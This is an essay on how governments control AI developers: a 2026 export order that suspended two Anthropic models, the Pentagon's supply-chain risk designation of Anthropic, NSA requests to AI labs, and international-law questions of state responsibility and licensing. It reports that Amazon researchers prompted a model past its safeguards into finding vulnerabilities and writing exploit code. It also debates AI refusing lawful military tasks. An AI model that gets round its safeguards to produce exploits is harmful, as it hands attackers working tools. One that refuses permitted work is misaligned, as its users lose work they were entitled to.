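| Power | How a government might use it | What it still couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a deployment | Order the developer to switch the model off | Make the developer offer a better one |
| Choose who has access | Let only listed hospitals use the model | Decide what those hospitals ask it to do |
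| Set terms as a customer | Buy the model for public hospitals only if the contract allows every lawful use | Change the terms for private hospitals |
| Direct or own the developer | Order the developer to supply public hospitals first, or buy most of its shares | Recall copies of weights that the developer has already published |

A government can hold one of these powers without the others, and even part-ownership may give it little control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to letting the government direct a company, because it allows the president to make companies prioritise contracts needed for national defence. But an order to supply the army doesn't let the government choose what the company sells to everyone else.

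Different agencies also hold different powers. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs most export controls and the Pentagon negotiates its own contracts, so Commerce can be restricting a model while the Pentagon is trying to buy it.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times and they hadn't objected.

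Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, according to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

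Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the written order as an export control directive to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

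The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but in practice it stopped the deployment for everyone. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners in the US, such as a French nurse working in Ohio. In the hospital example, the developer might receive a request from the hospital's software without knowing which doctor typed it, let alone the doctor's nationality.

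Andrew Reddie, who studies technology and security at Berkeley, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose (Reddie, 2026, in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). That is more plausible for Mythos 5 than for Fable, because Anthropic could perhaps have asked a few Mythos 5 partners to admit only verified citizens, but couldn't realistically have sorted Fable's users by citizenship in one evening.

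The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. The permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so the organisations did not have to sort their staff by nationality. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with officials.

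Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists several, including earlier government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice to officials of serious ways around the company's safeguards, and computing power for government research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. It succeeds in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic presents the commitments as its own, so it is unclear what the government could do if the company broke one.

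Amazon's part is odd because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service. Amazon could have stopped offering Fable on its own computers, but customers could still have used the model through Anthropic's app or another cloud company. It went to the government instead, and that set off a process that removed the model everywhere. Amazon wouldn't discuss the details but said governments often seek its advice on security risks.

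### When is an answer an export?

Export law normally applies when something crosses a border, but in the US it can also apply to sharing knowledge within the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, US law treats this as an export to China. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*, and the company may need a licence for it.

The theory fits some of Anthropic's staff fairly well, because a foreign engineer who can read the weights or the training code has seen technology she could take home. An ordinary customer of Fable only gets answers, which Reddie describes as access to a capability crossing the border without possession of the technology.

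Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export in that case would be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself. A customer of a hosted model never receives the weights. If each answer is an export, the controls should depend on what the answer contains, and most answers are harmless. The June order makes most sense if access to the capability is the export, since it covered people who would never ask a dangerous question. This interpretation is also the furthest from the traditional rules.

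The government could reply that someone who can use a hacking model whenever they like gets most of the benefit of owning it. That is a good reason to control access, but it doesn't show that the existing regulations do. Anthropic complied and the government lifted the order 18 days later, so no court tested the theory.

The theory also implies that a developer could face tighter controls on a hosted model, which it can quickly switch off, than on an open-weight model that it can never recall. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

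### Was the order justified?

An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration so the government could harden its own systems first. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Later reporting suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer warns that this account came from a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

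Anthropic replied that the technique was minor. The most serious jailbreaks, called "universal," unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and no tester had found one for Fable 5. The company then gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask.

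Whether those comparisons matter depends on what the government thinks justifies control. Hoefer distinguishes an *incremental-risk* approach, under which the case for control depends on what a model adds to the tools an adversary already has, from a *capability-based* one, under which a dangerous ability is enough. The incremental approach is the marginal-risk test from the debate over open weights. The June order is hard to justify under that test because a foreign hacker could have got the same help from Kimi.

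There is also a serious argument for the capability-based approach, which is that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, and by the time officials have proved that the ability is new, it may be too late. This approach is also much easier to run, since nobody has to keep track of what every other model can do. Hoefer worries that agencies will drift towards it for that reason alone, whether or not it is the better policy.

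On the evidence so far, Anthropic was right about the jailbreak. It ran the comparison itself, but anyone with access to the models and Amazon's report could check it. The government has a better case on Mythos 5, which attacked real systems in tests that summer. Those attacks support strict limits on who can use Mythos, but they are a poor reason to withdraw Fable, which has stronger filters, from everyone.

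The way the government made the decision is harder to defend. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In June the company received a phone call with a 90-minute deadline and a letter that gave no specific details of the threat. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. An emergency may leave no time for a hearing beforehand, but officials could have explained the evidence soon afterwards.

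Someone familiar with the episode called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute required approval. Hoefer worries that each of these decisions becomes a precedent, and that together they start to work like a rule nobody has debated.

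### Anthropic's two restrictions

The government was already Anthropic's customer when the dispute with the Pentagon began. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

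In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military systems and of contractors' work on them. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, because the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security while the label treated it as a danger.

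After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designations followed in early March under two statutes. Hegseth never carried out the threat to direct the company.

The Pentagon already had most of the practical control over Claude Gov. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. The government eventually accepted that Anthropic had no back door into a copy running on a national security system. But Anthropic's training affected what the model refused to do, and the company could train the next version differently. Of the six powers, the Pentagon's side controlled the running and monitoring of Claude Gov, and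 Anthropic controlled the weights.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Lin struck down the one made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system. She found no reasonable basis for thinking Anthropic would do that. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

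On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate a technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" further than Congress intended.

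The judges also emphasised different parts of Anthropic's control. Lin stressed that the company couldn't access or change a copy already in use. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

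Every developer that trains and updates a model has the same influence over it. Anthropic made this point when it asked for a rehearing on 13 October, saying the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The best reply is that Anthropic, unlike most suppliers, had named lawful tasks it didn't want its model to do. That gives the Pentagon a reason to worry about Anthropic in particular, but the reason is a disagreement over terms, which it could have dealt with by buying something else.

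The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

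For now, the government's single win is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work, including work by contractors, but it doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. The Pentagon also didn't always act in line with the supply chain risk label. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

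### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's best argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is a risk even if the supplier means no harm. If software refuses a lawful task during an operation, the commander has the same problem whether the refusal was malicious or principled.

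Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a more practical version of this argument on CNBC in November. He said that the companies in the Pentagon's supply chain make weapons, so a product they can't use for weapons development is a risk to the supply chain. He described Anthropic's terms more broadly than Lin did. Lin's account included two restrictions, and neither was a general ban on developing weapons.

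Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He defended the restrictions by arguing that the developer knows how its model fails. Anthropic's training and testing suggested that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because existing law wasn't written for what AI can now do with information about Americans. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

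The argument about reliability is strong, given how models behaved in the 2026 tests. A developer that thinks its product will kill the wrong people should say so and may reasonably refuse to sell it for that use. But this doesn't settle whether an elected government may accept the risk with someone else's model. The surveillance restriction is more of a political judgment. Congress is much better placed than a company to decide how far the state may watch its citizens, although a company can still decline to help while Congress hasn't acted.

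The best arguments on both sides don't require punishing the supplier. Hegseth said he had many other vendors that would never hold "veto power" over the department, so he could have ended the contract instead. Keeping Claude out of contractors' military work is easier to justify, since a contractor might build it into a weapon that the Pentagon depends on. A ban on unrelated business would not have made any weapon more reliable, and would mainly have pressured Anthropic to change its terms.

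### A request instead of an order

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

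The companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). It said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They said they had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. The statement doesn't mention a pause or a request for one. VandeHei (2026) says in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it is unclear whether every company complied.

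Officials and companies seem to have been worried about different things. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the labs' work, while the companies argued that slowing research wouldn't stop an adversary from making the same discoveries independently. Both can be right, because a pause leaves less for a spy to take but also gives defenders less warning of weaknesses that someone else may find.

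A request like this uses none of the four powers directly, but the companies know that the government has them. Anthropic had lost its two best models for more than two weeks after refusing an informal request in June, and a company that remembers this may well treat the next request as an order. But a company's agreement doesn't prove that the government was in control. As in the hospital example, the test is what the companies would have done without the request. They had reported the weaknesses themselves and had their own good reasons to keep the details secret, so they might have restricted access anyway.

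According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. Using the NSA has some merit because, by his account, it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for such dangers. It is also sensible to hide the details of a weakness while companies replace the affected encryption.

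That doesn't explain why the reviews themselves should be secret. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court because it had dated letters citing a statute. A developer that quietly delays a model after a phone call has no ruling to appeal. If the model later causes harm, an investigator may not know to ask what the NSA had seen.

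## Which state answers for a system that crosses borders?

The NSA could review models quietly because the companies that built them were American. But many deployments involve several countries. Suppose a US company trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf, runs it on servers in Ireland and sells it to hospitals in Brazil, which use it to suggest doses. If the model harms patients, four governments are connected to it. One or more may regulate the company and one or more may owe Brazil compensation, but not necessarily the same ones.

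Brazil has the most at stake but the least influence over how the company builds the model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes a real example of this imbalance, in which cancer-detection software misdiagnoses patients in poorer countries because its training data came from rich ones.

### Who may regulate, and who can

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own companies do. Many states also claim power over foreign conduct that has effects at home. In 1945, for example, a US court applied American competition law to foreign aluminium producers whose agreement affected imports. A state can also set conditions for selling in its market. These grounds overlap, so all four governments may regulate the model at once.

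Enforcing a rule is harder, because a state generally can't send inspectors or police into another country without that country's consent.

| Government | Why it may make rules | What it can do in practice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The company is American | Order the company to change or withdraw the model everywhere | Can't recall the weights if the company publishes them |
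| Gulf state | Training happens on its territory | Inspect the data centre or cut its power | Loses its hold when the weights leave |
| Ireland | The servers are on its territory | Inspect the servers or shut them down | The company can serve Brazil from elsewhere |
| Brazil | The model affects its people and the company wants its market | Ban hospitals from using it, fine the company's local business, block the service | Can't inspect the training or the weights |

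The Gulf state can lose its power soonest, because a 10-gigabit connection can carry a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 out of the country in nine minutes. After that, the state can punish the company for breaking its rules, but it can't stop the model. Ireland also enforces EU law, which places duties on foreign developers that sell in the EU, but the patients in this case are in Brazil.

The United States has the most practical power, as it showed in June when its order to Anthropic cut off everyone's access to two models. It can also influence what happens in the Gulf data centre through its controls on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China may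 follow with its own controls. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* reports that China's commerce ministry has met technology companies to consider restricting exports of their best models.

Brazil is in a better position than the table might suggest. In August 2024 a judge on its Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block the social network X, which had no legal representative in the country. Within six weeks X had appointed one, obeyed the court's other orders and paid about $5 million in fines, and Brazilians could use it again. A hospital supplier would probably give in sooner, since hospitals are much less likely than X's users to get around a block. But the threat of a block works only if the company would rather follow the rule than lose its Brazilian customers, and a smaller country may not have that leverage.

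Governments may also extend their criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that the UK might claim jurisdiction over more of the crimes that AI agents facilitate across borders. This would have little effect on a developer with no staff or property in the UK, unless another country agreed to hand over the suspects.

### When is a company's act the state's own?

Under the general rules in the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. Having power over a company therefore doesn't make a state responsible for everything the company does. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its articles aren't a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily.

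The wrong doses would probably fail on both counts. Few people think Germany owes Brazil compensation whenever a German car has bad brakes. A cross-border attack is a better test. Suppose agents running on the same model break into Brazil's electricity grid.

Article 4 covers a state's organs, such as its army and ministries. If a Gulf army unit sent the agents, the attack is the Gulf state's act, even though an American company trained the model. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes keeping three findings separate in such cases: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Evidence that the system was American would then prove nothing about who ordered the attack.

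Article 5 covers a company that the law empowers to use some of the state's authority. If the Gulf state passed a law letting the US company decide visa applications, those decisions would count as the state's, even if the company exceeded its powers. The company's ordinary sales to hospitals would not count as acts of the state.

Article 8 applies when a private group acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration*, Viñuales includes all three articles among the main ways to attribute conduct to a state.

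A licence alone normally satisfies none of them. When a health regulator approves a drug, the manufacturer still makes and sells it as its own business. Similarly, a US licence to release a model would permit the release, but it wouldn't be an instruction to attack anyone, and it wouldn't give the company public powers.

### Effective control and overall control

Article 8 leaves open how much control is enough. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, set a demanding test in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The United States had funded, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose targets. The court held that this support didn't make the contras' abuses American acts, because that would have required *effective control* of the particular operations in which the abuses happened. The United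 States was still responsible for its own acts, including laying mines in Nicaragua's harbours.

In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in *Tadić*, the case of a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. For an organised armed group, it required only *overall control*, meaning that the state funds or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its general military activity, but needn't direct each operation. The tribunal was deciding whether the war in Bosnia was international, which determined the charges it could apply. *Control in International Law* (Rikhof and Cocan, 2019) points out that the concept of control runs through several branches of the law. In 2007 the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility and kept its own stricter test.

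The table applies both tests to an attack on Brazil's grid by the company's agents.

| What the state did | Its own act under effective control? | Its own act under overall control? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed the model | No | No |
| Paid for the data centre | No | No |
| Paid for the company's hacking team and helped plan its general work | Probably not | Probably |
| Instructed the company to attack the grid | Yes | Yes |

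The tests give different results only in the third row, and that comparison is uncertain because the tribunal had armed forces in mind. A company has the hierarchy that the tribunal looked for, but most of its work isn't fighting. Under effective control, a state can easily pay for hacking and avoid blame by never asking about targets. Overall control could make a government responsible for attacks it didn't want, which might discourage it from funding legitimate security research.

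AI agents add a difficulty that neither court considered. Suppose a state hires the company to map weaknesses in the state's own networks, and the company's agents attack Brazil instead. Under the commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party doesn't normally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. If the state's army had run the same agents, the state would find it much harder to avoid responsibility, because a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their orders. Governments therefore have a perverse incentive to outsource risky AI work.

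### The duty to try to prevent harm

A state that isn't responsible for an attack can still be responsible for failing to stop it. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the ICJ held it responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to compensate the United States for fumes that a privately owned smelter sent across the border.

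Lawyers call this kind of duty *due diligence*. A state must make a reasonable effort, but it doesn't have to succeed. How much it must do depends on what it knew, or should have known, and on what it could have done. The ICJ's 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre shows how this duty differs from attribution. The court held that the massacre wasn't Serbia's own act, but that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide because it didn't use its influence over the people who committed it.

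Suppose Brazil tells Ireland at noon that the attack is coming from servers in Dublin. If Irish officials could have had the servers switched off that afternoon but waited two days, the delay would be hard to justify. The Gulf state could do very little by then. The United States could order the company to stop, and if the NSA had already tested the model and found that it could attack power grids, American officials could hardly claim they had no warning.

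A licence doesn't turn the company's conduct into the state's, but it matters because it gives the regulator test results and the power to refuse or withdraw permission. A government might therefore conclude that it's safer not to examine systems. The "should have known" standard reduces that incentive but probably doesn't remove it, since test results in the regulator's own files are much better evidence against the state than an argument about what officials should have found out.

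Deep-sea mining is a close comparison, because a company needs a state sponsor before it can mine the international seabed. In a 2011 advisory opinion, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said a sponsoring state must have suitable laws and enforce them. A state that does so doesn't have to pay for damage the company causes. The judges recognised that victims could then go without full compensation if the company ran out of money, and suggested a trust fund. A similar fund for AI, like insurance, would be too small to cover a $1 trillion disaster.

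Due diligence is also a weak basis for demanding action before release. Under the International Law Commission's (2007) articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. So Brazil couldn't use that duty to complain of careless American licensing before anything had gone wrong. In 2001 the commission also drafted separate articles that would have states authorise hazardous activities in advance and notify neighbours at risk. But these cover harm through an activity's "physical consequences", a phrase that suits dams and chemical plants better than software. States also haven't turned them into a treaty.

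Human rights law may help a little, since states must protect people's lives. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on states' international obligation to regulate AI, accepts that private companies have no such duty under that law but adds that this could change. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands accept that it is, while the UK said in 2021 that it saw too little state practice to establish such a rule.

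Brazil would then need a court to hear its claim. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent in some form, and the United States withdrew its general consent during the Nicaragua dispute.

### Could AI borrow from space law?

Space law makes states directly responsible for what companies do in space. In negotiations in the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private companies. As a compromise, Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty lets companies operate in space but makes states internationally responsible for their activities and requires states to give them "authorization and continuing supervision". Brazil wouldn't have to prove that a state had controlled the company, because the treaty makes the state responsible either way.

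The 1972 Liability Convention adds a duty to pay for damage. A state counts as a "launching state" if it launches an object, has someone else launch it, or provides the territory or the facility for the launch. One launch can therefore have several launching states. If the object does damage on the ground, they must pay even if nobody was careless, and the victim's government can claim the full amount from any one of them. If the same rules applied to AI and the attack caused $10 billion of physical damage, Brazil could collect all of it from the Gulf state, which would then have to recover the other governments' shares itself.

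The convention has rarely been tested. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

It isn't obvious what would count as a launch for AI. If launching means training the model, the Gulf state is liable and Ireland isn't. If it means making the model available, Ireland is liable and the Gulf state may not be. A rule that covered both would give Brazil more governments to claim from, but Ireland might owe billions for a model hosted on servers in Dublin for one week.

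Other differences are harder to fix with a better definition. Other countries can see a rocket launch, and states register the objects they put into orbit, but nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model. A launching state also stays liable after its company sells the satellite to a foreign buyer. Applying this rule to AI would make the United States pay for whatever anyone did with an altered copy of an American model, and the United States would almost certainly respond by banning open weights. The convention covers only death, injury and damage to property, so it might give Brazil nothing for stolen hospital records.

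Article VI would be easier to apply to AGI than the liability rules. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each has a home government that could authorise and supervise it while the weights stay on known computers. States might accept that duty if they had to pay only when they had failed to supervise. They, and especially the United States, which would face the most claims, are unlikely to accept unlimited liability without fault for an industry this large.

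### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to make home governments supervise without waiting for a disaster. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries whose regulators meet minimum standards. National regulators would continue to deal with companies.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national safety authorities and publishes the results. It can't ground an airline, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short. In shipping, ports can similarly detain vessels from countries that don't meet the standards.

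For AI, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips. If the Gulf state lost its certificate, the American company couldn't sell a model trained there to Brazil, even if the servers were in Ireland and the head office was in the United States. This is the best feature of the proposal, because a company would gain nothing by moving its training to the country with the weakest rules.

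Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. If Brazil kept buying from an uncertified country, it could lose its own certificate and with it access to other markets. Each government is normally tempted to let the others bear the cost of sanctions, but under this rule governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing it.

National inspection also lets developers avoid showing their secrets to foreign inspectors. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn about nuclear technology. But an audit of a regulator is only as reliable as the records it gets, and a government that wants its developers to win has a reason to present weak checks as strong ones.

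The trade ban would be hard to enforce. Brazilian officials could block a hosted model, but they couldn't tell by looking at a pump whether an engineer had used uncertified AI to design it. A bigger problem is the size of the country being cut off. Cutting off a small country's airlines costs the United States little, but cutting off American AI could be very expensive for Brazil, so if the United States refused to join, the other members might well make an exception for it. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence systems, such as the version of Claude that the Pentagon used.

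The members would first need to agree on minimum standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that jurisdictions outside the two leading powers cover much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea use both a definition based on a property of the model and a numerical threshold. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group. That seems realistic, but the trade threat is weak until the group includes some large markets.

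### What governments promised in 2026

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could help if agents from one country attacked the other, but it doesn't oblige either government to regulate a developer. Before meeting Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026)).

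The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported a more general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. They also still have to decide which operations count as major. The wording might allow an officer to approve a hundred AI-chosen targets in a minute.

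On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight (Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). His appeal is not binding, and his term ends this month. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, both of which the General Assembly established in August 2025 (dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026)).

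The Paris Call of 9 November comes closest to addressing Brazil's problem. Developers that signed it promised to disclose known risks, help qualified outsiders test their models and build ways to shut the models down. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports that the text is non-binding, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

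Ten companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The six governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. So the American company in the example may have made a promise that its own government hasn't. Ireland and Brazil weren't among the first signatories either, and the Gulf state was one of them only if it is Bahrain.

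## How would approval before release work, step by step?

Trager and colleagues' proposal for an international body that certifies national regulators depends on those regulators having a workable way to approve AI. Much of the debate about how to do that began in 2023 with Anderljung and colleagues, who gave three reasons for special rules on frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, and the abilities can spread quickly. They wanted governments to set safety standards, get information from developers and enforce the standards. Licensing was one option for enforcement, though they warned that a badly balanced scheme could stifle innovation. Some of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so people from companies that might need a licence helped put licensing on the agenda.

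### What would the licence cover?

A licence can cover a model, a company, a facility or a use. The closest parallel to licensing a model is aviation, where regulators approve each type of aircraft. Banking regulators license the company and then supervise how it operates. A facility licence for AI would cover a data centre, much as nuclear regulators license a power plant. A use licence covers one application, so a health regulator could license a hospital's dosing software without examining how the developer trained the underlying model. A use licence would not control a stolen model or one that the developer uses only internally.

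Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company because some risks don't belong to any one model. For example, a developer may be careless with secret algorithms, or an employee may sabotage the company's safety systems. Financial and insurance regulators often supervise companies too, because products in those industries change quickly.

Training computation is also hard to count. Suppose a training run crashes and the developer has to repeat some of the work from a saved copy. The steps that led to the finished model add up to 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the lost steps to 2 × 10²⁵. The model is below California's threshold if the law counts only the successful steps and above it if the law counts everything. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count failed experiments, the computation that produced artificial training data, and any learning that continues after release. Two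 states could set different rules, and a developer could plan its training to stay just under the threshold.

A threshold based on spending has similar problems. If the law covered companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, a company spending $1.2 billion could avoid the law by dividing the work between two affiliates, unless their spending was added together. A small company with a dangerous model could also fall below the threshold. Withdrawing a company's licence over one bad model could shut down all its products, so a regulator may never dare to do it.

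The argument for regulating companies is strongest on whom the law should cover. It does not establish what a covered company must prove before a release, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements would still concern particular models. A legislature could use spending to decide which companies need approval and still require them to get the regulator's approval for each model.

### From plan to certificate

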